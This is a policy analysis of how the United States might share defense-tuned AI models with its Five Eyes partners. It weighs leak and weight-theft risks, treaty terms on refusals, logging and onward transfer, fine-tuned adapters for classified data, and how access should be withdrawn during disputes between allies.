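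In a middle case, one partner hosts a copy for the others. A single site in Britain serving all four partners would bring the total to six instead of 11 and raise the five-year chance of theft at the low rate to only 3%. The other three would have to trust Britain with their prompts, and all four would lose the model if that site failed.

### What refusing would cost

A simple test for sharing a model with another government is whether the benefit exceeds the added chance of harm multiplied by the damage. The benefit is what Washington would lose by refusing. An estimate that counts only leaks will always favor refusal, because refusing adds no risk of a leak.

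This estimate uses invented damage figures of $1 billion for a first theft of the weights and $50 million for an ordinary leak by a user. In the worked example, the partners' users add between 0.021 and 0.21 expected leaks over five years, or about $1 million to $10 million in expected damage. Giving weights to all four partners would also raise the chance of a theft by between 2.9 and 27 percentage points, adding a further $29 million to $274 million.

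Under these assumptions, a benefit of about $2 million a year, roughly the cost of employing a dozen analysts, would be enough to justify hosted access. Saving each of the 4,200 partner users 1% of their working time would free the equivalent of 42 people. Transferring the weights would need a much stronger case, and the range of estimates is so wide that an honest official could decide either way.

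This accounting is flawed in practice because the partner would get most of the time saved while the United States carried much of the risk. The relevant benefit for Washington is what it gets back from partners. Partner agencies collect intelligence that the United States does not, and an analyst in Canberra who gets through more intercepts can send more reports to American readers. American developers also received Britain's work on testing some new models before releasing them. If refusing them access led partners to share less or more slowly, American agencies would bear some of the loss.

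Partners that are refused access can still retrain Llama for intelligence work or pay a domestic company to build a model. Such a model would put no American weights at risk, which is an advantage. But it might be less capable, American operators would see none of its logs, and officers at a joint headquarters could be using two systems that give different answers to the same question.

Nobody has published a measurement of these benefits, but a trial like the NSA's trial of Tempora could provide one. A five-month trial of a hosted model with 300 partner analysts, as many as in the NSA's, could compare the number of reports they produced with the number produced by similar analysts without the model. The expected number of leaks from such a trial would be about 1/8,000 at the low value of h and 1/800 at the high value.

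## Terms to attach to an ally's access

Even a five-month trial with 300 partner analysts would need written terms on what the analysts may do with the model and how either government would learn of violations. Much of the wording can come from existing agreements on classified information. Those agreements protect documents well, but they offer much less protection when a cleared user on an approved network asks a model to do something its supplier never intended.

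### What existing agreements require

The United States has a general security agreement with each partner. Britain's dates from 1961 and gained an annex on industrial security in 1984, according to a later treaty text from the UK government. Such agreements usually limit use and third-party transfers, protect proprietary rights, and provide for reports of compromised information and visits by each other's security authorities, according to Public Services and Procurement Canada's *International security issues*.

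Australia's agreement with the United States is the best documented. In 2000 the United States asked for a binding treaty to replace three older arrangements, and the two governments signed one in June 2002. The recipient may use information only for the purpose for which it was provided, needs written consent to pass it on, and must report a suspected loss immediately. When an Australian parliamentary committee reviewed the treaty that year, officials told it that there was no formal monitoring, only regular contact between the two security authorities, which might include visits.

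New Zealand's 1952 agreement is secret, and the government needed American permission to release even a one-page outline of it, the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Unclassified summary of the General Security of Information Agreement* (2022). According to the summary, amendments in 1982 added investigative and monitoring steps for some military information, so New Zealand has accepted such duties before.

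These agreements have two gaps when applied to models. They cover classified information, but a model's weights may be unclassified. They also treat a security incident as a leak of information. Britain's agreement with Hungary (UK government, 2026), for example, defines one as an unlawful act or omission that leads to unauthorized access, disclosure, misappropriation, loss or compromise. An authorized analyst who used a model to track a journalist could break the law without causing an incident under that definition.

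The UK Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Agreement for the Exchange of Naval Nuclear Propulsion Information* (2024) is a better starting point. The AUKUS countries began sharing submarine reactor information under it in 2022. It protects unclassified as well as classified information, covers any use "derived from" what a country shared, and lets each country's security staff examine the others' procedures "at first hand". Its terms did not allow it to run past the end of 2025, and the three governments have since signed a broader agreement, which the UK government (2024) also published. The older agreement's wording is still useful, although it is no longer in force.

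An ally should also ask to see the American agency's contract with the developer. The Intercept had to sue for more than 400 pages of the Pentagon's contract papers with four AI companies, and many of the pages it received were heavily redacted (Biddle, 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*). Without the contract, the ally can't tell which limits American agencies accepted or what rights they bought.

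### Which refusals to loosen

The Pentagon asked OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates", according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). A refusal rate is a poor term for an agreement because it doesn't show which requests the model refuses. Suppose 980 of every 1,000 requests are for translations and 20 are for malware. A model would have a 2% refusal rate whether it refused only the malware requests or wrote all the malware and refused 20 translations.

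Better terms would list tasks and say, for each one, whether the model should help everyone, only certain units, or no one. Reading classified reports would be on every partner's list. The model would write exploits only for units with legal authority to use them.

The partner then has to choose between the behavior American agencies get and a version of its own. If it shares the American version, the developer needs only one set of tests, and staff at a joint headquarters get the same answers. A national version would fit the partner's law better, but the developer would have to retrain and retest it with every update, perhaps for a few hundred users. A cheaper compromise, probably enough for most partners, is to keep the same weights and put national rules in the standing instructions and in the classifiers that screen requests. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026)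 says that the company already runs and updates its own classifiers for the Pentagon and does not supply "guardrails off" models.

The partner should not expect a guarantee that the model works. Under the naval nuclear agreement, the supplier does not warrant that its information is accurate or suitable, and the recipient is responsible for using it. An AI supplier would probably want the same protection, so the partner should ask for the test results and the right to run its own tests.

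### What "lawful use" would mean

OpenAI's published contract wording lets the Pentagon use its models "for all lawful purposes" and cites the American laws that govern intelligence work. It bars intentional domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals". That ban, like Anthropic's limit, would not protect the British public.

Britain's duties are also wider than America's. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds Britain but not the United States, gives "everyone" a right to respect for private life. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights held, in *Wieder and Guarnieri v. the United Kingdom*, that this right covers people living abroad whose communications British agencies intercept in Britain. A search about someone in Berlin could therefore comply with the American wording and still violate the convention.

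All four partners have joined the Convention on Cluster Munitions, but the United States has not. Article 1 forbids members to use these weapons or to "assist, encourage or induce anyone" to do so. Article 21 lets members fight alongside countries that use them, but a member may not expressly request their use when that member alone controls the choice of munitions. Suppose a Canadian officer at an American-led headquarters asks a model for ways to stop an armored column, and the model ranks a cluster munition first. An American officer could lawfully pass that answer on, but the Canadian would need legal advice first. A version of the model for Canada should therefore leave the option out.

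The simplest solution is to require each use to comply with both countries' laws, as the NSA did for searches of Britain's Tempora. But an American host would then have to apply rules it may not be able to see. The New Zealand Defence Force, for example, writes legal restrictions for work on partners' systems but withholds their text from the public. The host would need a copy of the restrictions or a New Zealand lawyer to answer questions.

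Under the naval nuclear agreement's neater approach, each country follows its own law, and a separate paragraph requires international nuclear safeguards for Australia alone. An AI agreement could similarly have a short schedule for each partner. The parties could also omit "all lawful use" and rely on the task list. According to thezvi's *A Tale of Three Contracts*, such wording is atypical in defense contracts, and Anthropic's original contract did not have it.

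The agreement with a partner should also state explicitly that if laws change, stricter ones apply at once and looser ones apply only after both sides agree. OpenAI says its contract refers to surveillance and weapons laws as they stand today, so loosening them later would not expand what the Pentagon may do. The published wording is less clear, because it gives an edition date only for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons.

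### Users, contractors and onward transfer

Under the naval nuclear agreement, a clearance or a senior rank is not enough for access, because the person's duties must also require it. Nobody from outside the three countries may have access, and a Briton working for the Australian navy would need the British government's consent. The looser alternative is to trust the partner's vetting. The United States accepted, in a diplomatic note that the UK government published, that employees with British clearances may see classified American defense items under the 1961 agreement.

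The partner's own clearance is enough for an analyst with a hosted account, because the host can suspend the account. Both governments should approve by name anyone who can copy the weights. Few people would need this approval, so it would add little work.

For contractors, the agreement should require the same security terms in every subcontract and a register of approved sites, as the naval nuclear agreement does. The Government of Canada's *International bilateral security instruments* describes a working group that includes all five countries and maintains common templates for industrial security, which the drafters could use as a starting point. According to the UK government (2020), an older defense trade treaty requires American items in Britain to carry a marking and places them under the Official Secrets Act instead of US license controls. A similar rule for the models would expose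 contractors' staff to prosecution in their own country as well as the loss of a foreign contract.

Onward transfer needs a more exact definition for models than it has for documents. Giving a third country the weights or a login clearly counts. Passing on a model's answer should count only if the answer contains American information. If every answer counted, an Australian analyst would need Washington's consent to send New Zealand a translation of Australia's own intercept. The agreement should still prohibit collecting answers in bulk to train another model.

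### Logs and incidents

An American host will want to read the logs to catch misuse, but the partner will want to keep its questions private, so they can divide access to the logs. The host would see the account, time, volume and an automatic risk score for each request, and only the partner's inspectors would read the text. If a score was high, the host could ask the inspectors for an explanation. The host would then depend on the inspectors' honesty, so a supplier that distrusts a partner's oversight should insist on joint review of a random sample of requests.

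The agreement should also name the partner's own overseers. In 2002 some members of the Australian committee believed that American legislators had better access to certain sites in Australia than they did. Officials later told the committee that since 1996 members of the Australian Parliament had made 14 visits to Pine Gap, the joint intelligence facility in central Australia, and US congressional staff had made 17. If the agreement doesn't mention an inspector-general or a parliamentary committee, officials may later argue that it excludes that body.

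A year would be too short a time to keep logs, since Peter Williams's thefts from Trenchant took 30 months to surface. But old prompts are also worth stealing, so it would be reasonable to keep records of accounts, times and volumes for five years and the logged text for one, unless an inquiry needs it longer.

The naval nuclear agreement requires prompt reports of a loss, an immediate investigation by the country where it happened, and notice of the findings to the country that supplied the information. It sets no deadline in hours. A deadline matters more for a model because the host can block a stolen login once it learns of the theft. A limit of 24 hours after the first suspicion would be reasonable. The duty to report should cover unusual copying from the servers, new ways around the model's remaining refusals, and unlawful use by authorized staff. It should apply to both countries,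 so that an American host has to tell Australia when someone has stolen Australian prompts.

Under both the Australian treaty and the naval nuclear agreement, the governments must settle disputes by consulting each other and cannot take them to a court or tribunal. These terms therefore depend heavily on each side being able to find a breach and prove it to the other.

### Updates and retirement

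Developers replace models faster than governments can move off them. More than six months after President Trump's order to drop Anthropic, the Pentagon still had to move about a tenth of its classified AI work. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said relying on one model had been a mistake whatever the merits of the dispute. A partner with fewer engineers should ask for at least nine months' notice before a developer retires a model, and keep a second supplier ready.

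Freezing a model version keeps the partner's tests valid but leaves known weaknesses in place. Automatic updates fix those weaknesses but may change how the model answers. The agreement can let security fixes take effect at once and hold other changes until the partner has tested them for, say, 30 days.

The access agreement also has to specify whether the partner gets the next model. Under an early British–American policy statement in the U.S. State Department's historical records, the two governments would share military information by default, but either could exempt a newly developed field by notifying the other. A similar rule would give a partner each new model unless Washington objected in writing. This would make planning easier than requiring a new application every few months. American officials may prefer applications, because a new model can have abilities that nobody considered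 when approving the old one.

Someone must also pay to retire the model. In June 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for US civilian agencies, proposed a contract clause that would cap what a contractor can owe for decommissioning, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). A partner should find out whether its supplier expects a similar cap.

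### How a breach would show

| Clause | Likely sign of a breach | Who would probably notice first |
|---|---|---|
| Loosened refusals | A fixed set of test requests gets different answers | The partner's testers |
| Lawful use | Prompts about protected people or banned weapons | The partner's inspectors, if they read the text |
| Nationality and clearance | An account stays active after its holder's clearance ends | Whoever compares accounts with vetting records |
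| Contractors | Logins or servers at a site missing from the register | The host, or visiting inspectors |
| Sharing a login or harvesting answers | One account works around the clock or asks thousands of similar questions | The host |
| Passing on the weights | Possibly none | Possibly nobody |
| Logging | The two governments' counts of requests differ | Either side, if both keep a count |
| Notice of incidents | News of a breach arrives from the press or a third country | The side that should have heard first |
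| Updates and retirement | Test results shift without warning | The partner's testers |

The partner is best placed to notice several of these breaches, including some that its own staff would commit. If Washington doubts that a partner would report its own breaches, more detailed terms won't help much. Joint inspections might help, and keeping the weights under American control would too, because it removes the one breach in the table that may leave no sign.

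### A model trained on a partner's secrets

The hardest clause concerns a model that a developer has fine-tuned on the partner's classified data. The Lowy Institute's *Why “Australian AIs only” is harder than it sounds* (September 2026) describes a hypothetical Australian defense model that gets better at identifying an adversary's submarines after years of AUSTEO intelligence are used to improve it. The original files keep their marking, but the marking does not determine who controls the model's new skill, and the article argues that existing information-sharing rules barely address this question.

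The naval nuclear agreement suggests that this is slightly too pessimistic, since its terms cover any use "derived from" shared information. Governments can write such a rule for models too, but proving that a particular skill came from particular files is much harder than writing the rule.

The article compares the problem to that of the F-35 fighter, which needs regular software updates to be useful. In 2020, Australia and Britain opened a laboratory at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida to write the aircraft's mission data files. King's *Canada raises flag joining international reprogramming lab team* explains that these files help the jet use threats' electronic signals to identify, locate and counter them. Canada has since joined the laboratory and plans to have more than 20 people there.

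The F-35 laboratory at Eglin Air Force Base is next door to its American equivalent, according to AviationPros' *United Kingdom, Australia Open F-35 Lab at Eglin AFB* (2020). Janes reported that it lets the three countries quickly reprogram their jets for their own missions. Yet it depends on an American base and an American manufacturer, since Lockheed Martin is building its new production line, according to Shephard Media's *Lockheed Martin to add new F-35 Mission Data Load production line*. It is therefore a good precedent for a partner controlling sensitive content on American soil.

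The F-35 comparison is weaker on separating a partner's data from the system. Crews load mission data onto an F-35 from a portable hard drive, and the partner can replace or erase the file without rebuilding the jet. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the model's own weights, and nobody can reliably remove what the model learned from Australian data. Engineers can come closer to the F-35 arrangement by training an adapter, a small file of extra weights that runs alongside an unchanged base model. Australia could store the adapter separately, mark it AUSTEO (Australian Eyes Only) and delete it. Each partner should have its own adapter, because a model trained on Australian and British secrets together would need both countries' consent for every release.

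An adapter works only with the base model it was trained on, and the Lowy Institute article points out that Anthropic may retire a model within months. The agreement should give Australia the training data, the tests and the procedure for making a new adapter, because these would remain useful after the model is retired.

**Ownership.** Owning the training data doesn't settle who owns the resulting model. The Decoder reported that the Pentagon would keep ownership of its classified data under a plan to let companies train on it. GSA's June proposal protects the "Background Data" a contractor had before the contract. A sensible division for an ally would be similar, with the developer keeping the base model and the partner owning its data and the adapter.

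The naval nuclear agreement would give a different result. If one country makes an invention using another's information, the country that supplied the information gets the rights in its own territory, but the inventing country keeps a free, permanent license for government use and mutual defense. If Americans trained a model on Australian secrets, that rule would let US agencies keep using it. Australia might accept this for data it already shares with Washington, perhaps in exchange for a cheaper model, but the rule would defeat the purpose of an AUSTEO marking. The rule also binds only governments and bodies they own or control, so a private developer would have to sign a separate agreement.

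**Who may use it.** By default, only the partner should use the adapter, and its allies should ask it for outputs. If American engineers handle AUSTEO (Australian Eyes Only) files during training, they have already seen what the marking forbids them to see. Australian staff would therefore have to do the training, either with a copy of the base weights or on protected hardware that hides the weights from them. Either the supplier has to accept some risk to its model, or Australia has to re-mark the data so that selected Americans can work with it. The negotiators should settle this before they discuss ownership, because it may end the project.

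When the arrangement ends, the developer or host should delete the partner's data, the adapter, any partly trained versions, backups, and examples that a model generated from secret material. The partner should delete any base weights it holds. The naval nuclear agreement lets a country demand the return or destruction of its information after a serious breach, and the protections continue for as long as the recipient holds any of it. Under the agreement, officials record the destruction of top secret papers, which they can burn or shred. A signed record of a model's deletion is weaker evidence, because it cannot show that no other copy exists.

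Australia could plant a few invented phrases in the training data and later test whether newer American models reproduce them. A match would be strong evidence of a breach, but finding none would prove little, since a model can gain a skill from data without memorizing its wording. A sudden improvement at recognizing the same submarines would also be suspicious, but the US Navy has its own recordings that could explain it.

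A partner that cannot accept that doubt should keep its secrets out of the weights. The model can instead read the relevant files each time someone asks a question, on machines that the partner's staff run. It may perform less well than a fine-tuned model, but Australia, for example, could keep the AUSTEO marking on its files and withdraw any of them the same day.

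## Planning for a dispute between allies

Closing accounts and deleting an adapter are simple when both governments want an arrangement to end, but a dispute leaves much less time. In 1985 the United States cut ties with New Zealand within days of being refused a ship visit. In 2025 it stopped giving Ukraine intelligence five days after a heated exchange between the two presidents, and in June 2026 an export directive took Anthropic's newest models offline in an evening. But the Pentagon needed more than six months to move its work off Claude. A partner that starts looking for a substitute on the day it loses access could spend months without one, so the two governments need to plan how access will end before the model is released.

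### Disputes since 1985

| Dispute | Cause | What stopped | What continued | How long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and New Zealand, 1985 | Ban on nuclear ship visits | Exercises and some intelligence | Signals intelligence links | Nearly 30 years until ties were almost normal |
| US and Britain, 2019–2020 | Huawei equipment in 5G networks | Nothing known | Intelligence sharing | More than a year of threats |
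| US and Canada, February 2025 | Reported proposal to expel Canada from Five Eyes | Nothing known | Canada's membership | Denied the same day |
| US and all four partners, July 2025 | No reason given | Intelligence on Russia–Ukraine peace talks (reported, denied) | Diplomatic information; military planning | No public end date |
| Britain and US, autumn 2025 | Legality of US strikes on boats | British intelligence on suspected drug boats (reported) | Other sharing, as far as is known | No public end date |
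| US and Canada, November 2026 | Defense spending and wider tensions | Some informal military contact | Intelligence, NATO and joint air defense | Continuing |

In February 1985, New Zealand Prime Minister David Lange's government refused a visit by the USS Buchanan because the United States would not say whether the ship carried nuclear weapons. Within days, the United States cut "visible" intelligence and military ties, according to NZHistory's *USS Buchanan refused entry to NZ*. A December 1985 newspaper article on Papers Past says the United States stopped intelligence sharing altogether, but Time's *A Rise in the Temperature* listed only "some" of it among the cuts.

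New Zealand's records support Time's version. Lange's papers included the GCSB's top-secret annual report for 1985–86. The NZ Herald found that the flow of American intelligence had dropped but the agency had kept significant links with its American counterparts. Schneier (2006), in *New Zealand Espionage History*, quotes the report's statement that most of the raw traffic the GCSB used came from "GCHQ/NSA sources". That phrase combines the British and American agencies, so GCHQ may have made up for some of what the NSA withheld. The GCSB stayed in the Five Eyes signals network and opened a new interception station at Waihopai in 1989, according to Te Ara's *Nuclear-free New Zealand*.

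The Reagan administration thought the cuts were unlikely in themselves to change New Zealand's policy but would send a political message, according to a White House paper in the Reagan Library. The paper ruled out economic sanctions. In October 1985 the National Security Council's *U.S. Policy on the New Zealand Port Access Issue* kept the cuts in place "subject to further review". Although New Zealand never lifted its ban, the National Bureau of Asian Research (2014) puts the near-complete return to normal relations in June 2014, when a New Zealand navy ship docked at an American base in Hawaii.

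From 2019, American officials warned that they might share less intelligence with countries that used equipment from Huawei, a Chinese manufacturer, in their 5G phone networks. Britain still allowed the company a limited role in January 2020. It reversed course that July, banning new purchases from the end of the year and ordering companies to remove existing equipment by 2027. Ministers attributed the reversal to a new American export rule that cut Huawei off from chips made with US technology, which made its future equipment harder to vouch for. By their account, the export rule changed British policy after the warnings about intelligence sharing had failed to do so.

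In February 2025, the Financial Times reported that Peter Navarro, a White House trade adviser, had proposed expelling Canada from Five Eyes. Navarro denied it and said the United States would never put its security at risk with allies like Canada. No cut in intelligence sharing is known to have followed.

On July 20, 2025, the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, reportedly barred American agencies from sharing intelligence on the Russia–Ukraine peace talks with the other four Five Eyes countries. The agencies could share only what was already public, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Trump's intelligence chief ordered halt to intelligence sharing on Russia-Ukraine peace talks* (2025), which relays a CBS report. The ban did not cover information obtained through diplomats or information about military planning. Gabbard's office later denied the report, and New Zealand's agencies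 refused to say whether they had lost access to any intelligence, according to RNZ's *Spy agencies quiet on reported US blocking of Five Eyes intel sharing* (2025).

Ukraine itself, which is not in Five Eyes, had fared worse that March, when the United States stopped sharing intelligence with it while it was at war. The United States soon reversed the decision, but as the Atlantic Council's *Without allies and partners, the US risks being alienated* (2026) observes, Ukraine and its allies now know that the intelligence can disappear at any time.

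Britain has intelligence assets in its Caribbean territories and had for years helped the US Coast Guard find boats suspected of carrying drugs. The Coast Guard would stop the boats and detain the crews, but in September 2025 the US military began destroying such boats instead. Britain then stopped sharing this intelligence because it thought the strikes were illegal and did not want to be complicit, according to *UK suspends some intelligence sharing with US over boat strike concerns* (Bertrand, 2025). Bertrand's sources were anonymous, but Downing Street did not deny the report, according to *UK halts sharing some intel with US over deadly Caribbean strikes* (Daily Sabah, 2025). Canada kept working with the Coast Guard but told Washington not to use Canadian intelligence to target boats.

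The halt reduced Britain's legal exposure but did not end the strikes. Bertrand gave a death toll of 76, and Just Security's *The International Law Obligation of States to Stop Intelligence Support* (2025) soon put it at 83. Britain's decision also shows that the partner may be the one that wants to stop. A British agency might want to keep using an American model but ensure that nothing it produces with the model supports a strike it considers unlawful.

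**Canada in 2026.** In November, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth restricted military ties with Canada in a classified memo that reporters have not seen. His spokesman said it would not affect defense intelligence, NATO or NORAD, the two countries' joint air defense command (The Washington Post, *In secret memo, Hegseth restricts U.S.-Canada defense relationship*, 2026). Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, said it mainly discouraged informal and social contact without permission. Canada's defense minister, David McGuinty, had not seen the memo either, and told reporters that cooperation on defense and intelligence was continuing (Hollingsworth, *Canada, U.S. leaders respond to Pentagon memo report*, 2026).

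The memo followed the suspension of an 86-year-old joint defense board, according to YAC News' *Hegseth secretly restricts military ties with Canada as tensions deepen* (2026). Euronews' *Pentagon accuses Canada of failing as a credible defence partner* (2026) reported that days later the Pentagon accused Canada of failing as a credible partner, citing the country's defense spending and its review of its F-35 purchase. An official deciding now whether to give Canada a defense-tuned model would be doing so during a dispute.

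### How far working links outlast political ones

In most of these disputes, the formal cut was partial and the agencies kept their own links. The best evidence is New Zealand, whose signals agency kept working with its partners through a break that lasted decades. Britain's halt was also partial, covering one subject in one region.

Gabbard's reported order fits the pattern less well. It was narrow, but it kept the material inside whichever agency had collected it, so an American analyst at another agency would have had none of it to pass on to a friendly British colleague. The Huawei and Navarro episodes can't test the pattern, because no intelligence sharing is known to have stopped in either.

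In 2026, an official from one of the Five Eyes countries told The Washington Post that the US government had given no formal sign of a change, but that US officials had shared less over the past year "across a number of platforms". If that is right, the working links weakened while the formal ones stayed in place, the reverse of what happened to New Zealand.

The slowdown in sharing may have a less hostile explanation. Banco and Landay (2026), in *Exclusive-US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say*, found that sharing had also slowed, and sometimes stopped, within the US government itself. A partner that receives fewer reports may not be able to tell whether Washington is punishing it or has become disorganized. Whatever the cause, Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, has been looking for new partners to reduce Britain's reliance on American data, according to Intelligence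 Online's *Blaise Metreweli, prospectrice éperdue d'alliances de renseignement face à l'instabilité américaine* (2026).

Much of the reassurance in these cases also came from ministers and spokesmen, who would have said the same if sharing had fallen by a third. The GCSB's annual report is better evidence because it was written with no expectation that the public would read it.

### Why a model is easier to cut off

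Intelligence sharing runs through thousands of separate reports, feeds and personal contacts, so an angry government can stop sharing on one subject while analysts carry on with the rest. But a hosted model reaches its users through one company and one connection. In June 2026, the power to end access lay with the commerce secretary and the developer, neither of whom belonged to the network of agencies that had kept New Zealand supplied with intelligence in 1985.

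They also could not cut off access partially, because Anthropic could not check its users' nationality. The host of a defense-tuned model would know every account holder, so it could restrict a partner's access selectively, for example by blocking requests for exploits while leaving translation available. But someone has to build and test those controls before a dispute starts.

Hosted access therefore protects the supplier in a dispute and exposes the user, who may lose the model halfway through an operation.

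Unlike with hosted access, a partner that has the weights can keep using the model during a dispute, and Washington can only ask it to delete the file. A friendly government would probably agree, but Washington would be least willing to trust its word during a dispute. Officials who approve a transfer of weights should therefore assume it is permanent. Encrypted weights with an expiring key fall between hosted access and a full transfer.

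### What Australian officials told Parliament

At a parliamentary hearing in Canberra in September 2026, two senior Australian officials described the concerns of a government that uses another country's models. One of them, Abigail Bradshaw, who heads the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), said her agency had the most advanced models available, but that its access was "entirely reliant on digital connection with the United States". She wanted companies to host models in Australia for resilience, according to Information Age's *Matter of urgency* (2026). She also said the ASD was learning about AI systems' abnormal behavior largely from the press and voluntary conversations.

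Chris Crozier, the Australian defense department's chief AI and information officer, said Defence could not work with offshore technology "where someone can have a bad day and turn it off". He wanted the computing power, applications, data and decision making all to be in Australia.

Bradshaw and Crozier raised separate problems. A model hosted in a Canberra data center would keep working if a cable were cut, which would address Bradshaw's concern about the connection. It would address Crozier's concern only if nobody in the United States could order the operator to switch the model off. The ASD, which uses its access for cyber defense, could perhaps tolerate an outage of a day, but an hour might matter to the forces in a conflict that Crozier had in mind.

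### What the remedies would cost

**Local hosting** is the remedy Bradshaw proposed, and Australia is already bidding for data centers that could provide it. Local hosting requires secure buildings, scarce chips and guards, and it puts another copy of the weights within reach of foreign spies. It also leaves American companies in charge. The United States Studies Centre's *Sovereignty through managed dependence* warns that US-operated data centers abroad give Washington "jurisdictional hooks" for directing their operators. Australian law and contracts would help Canberra resist such an order, but they might not be enough. Australia also has no alternative to Amazon's top-secret cloud, which should start operating in 2027.

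**A national model** could not be switched off from abroad, though Australia would still need chips designed in the United States. The Strategist's *Not at the frontier, but at least Australian* argues for building one and for making foreign data center companies reserve some of their capacity for Australia. The most detailed proposal would cost A$4.5 billion to A$5 billion over five years. The United States Studies Centre replies that this is not enough to build a leading model. It cites an estimate of about US$500 billion for reaching the frontier, more than a hundred times as much, and argues that national developers in France and Canada are falling further behind despite heavy investment.

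The center concludes that a lagging model "answers no strategic need", which seems too strong for a substitute meant to keep essential work going after a cut-off. Such a substitute need not match the model it replaces. An older model that translates intercepts adequately would be far better than none. Retraining a model whose weights are already public, such as Llama, would provide that capability at a small fraction of the price. The retrained model would be much less help to a team that depended on the best model's hacking ability.

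Using several suppliers would protect a partner if one company failed, raised its prices or fell out with the Pentagon as Anthropic did. The partner would have to pay for a second set of contracts, security reviews and tests, and staff would have to learn how two models behave. If both suppliers are American, a single export order could still stop both. The partner therefore needs either a non-American second supplier or a second model whose weights it holds, even if that model performs less well.

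**Managed dependence** is the United States Studies Centre's own answer. It starts from the view that Australia cannot avoid relying on American AI and should bargain for good terms before anything goes wrong. The center proposes three sets of negotiations:

- with the US government, for a technology agreement that exempts Australia from export controls on frontier models
- with developers, for models as capable as those used in the United States, available on classified systems and without unreasonable restrictions
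- with cloud companies, for guaranteed capacity and prices in return for planning approvals and access to the power grid

Australia would strengthen its position by becoming hard to replace. It could process critical minerals, host the data centers where American companies train models, and test models for national security risks. Gallium is used to make chips, and the center projects that Australia could supply 32% of the gallium processed outside China by 2028–29, or 55% with a second plant. These projections assume that every announced plant opens on time and runs at full capacity.

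Australia would have to spend public money on mineral plants, provide land and electricity for data centers, and accept the political difficulty of approving a mine on strategic grounds. The center thinks Australia would also have to give up an obvious bargaining tool, the threat to withhold its assets, because such a threat from a close ally would damage the trust that makes those assets valuable.

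A new exemption would be worth having because the existing AUKUS exemption does not obviously cover a model streamed from an American data center, as The Strategist's *Australia just learned an old lesson from the AI age* notes. But a new agreement could also fail. The United States made its technology deal with Britain conditional on progress in unrelated trade talks, which let it suspend the deal as punishment. The center wants Australia's deal not to depend on other negotiations, but concedes that an agreement is "only as durable as the interest sustaining it". New Zealand was a trusted ally in 1984, yet the United States suspended its security obligations to New Zealand two years later, after a dispute over visits by nuclear ships.

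Managed dependence makes a cut-off less likely, but it leaves analysts without a model if one happens. A partner would address both problems by negotiating access to the best model and keeping an older one on its own machines for the few tasks that cannot stop. The Strategist's *To maintain access to frontier AI, decide where independence matters most* (2026) similarly argues that Australia should choose where it needs independence. The Atlantic Council reported that some Australian experts have called for a classified audit of the country's dependence on Washington, which would be a cheap way to start making that choice.

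### A withdrawal procedure

The agreement should distinguish suspensions made for security reasons from those made for political reasons. If someone steals a login, the host has to block it at once, and should block only the affected accounts. If the governments fall out over trade or a military operation, the model is no more dangerous than before, and the partner can reasonably ask for 30 days' notice. Without that distinction, an official could present a political suspension as a security measure and skip the notice.

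The procedure below is a proposal, and its time limits are starting points for negotiation.

| Stage | United States and the developer | Partner |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Name the officials who may suspend access; build controls that can block single tasks or accounts | List the tasks that cannot stop; install a substitute and work a full day on it every three months |
| Notice of a political suspension | Give the reason and the date in writing; open no new accounts | Move essential work to the substitute; warn deployed forces |
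| During the 30 days | Restrict the disputed uses first and leave the others running | Copy out logs, adapters and saved work |
| Access ends | Close accounts; stop renewing keys; keep the partner's data available for another 30 days, then delete it | Delete any weights and backups; let American inspectors check the servers |
| While access is suspended | Keep reporting security incidents that affect the partner | Keep reporting suspected thefts of the model |
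| After 90 days | Restore access unless a named official renews the suspension in writing | Retest the model before using it again |

Incident reports should continue throughout, because a stolen model or stolen prompts would still harm both countries. Past disputes suggest that this reporting is also the part of the arrangement most likely to survive, since it depends on technical staff who already know each other. The 90-day limit is a response to New Zealand's experience, in which a temporary measure "subject to further review" remained in place for more than two decades after the Cold War ended.

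The partner needs its own right to withdraw its data, or to forbid a particular use of its material, without losing access to everything else. Britain could then refuse to support boat strikes and still use the model to translate Russian intercepts.

Some steps will fail in a serious enough dispute. For example, a notice period in a contract would not have helped in June, because Anthropic faced criminal penalties if it kept serving foreigners. Only a binding commitment from the US government could make the 30 days' notice dependable, and a later administration might withdraw from that commitment. A partner should not let essential work depend on the American model until it has completed a full day of that work on its substitute.
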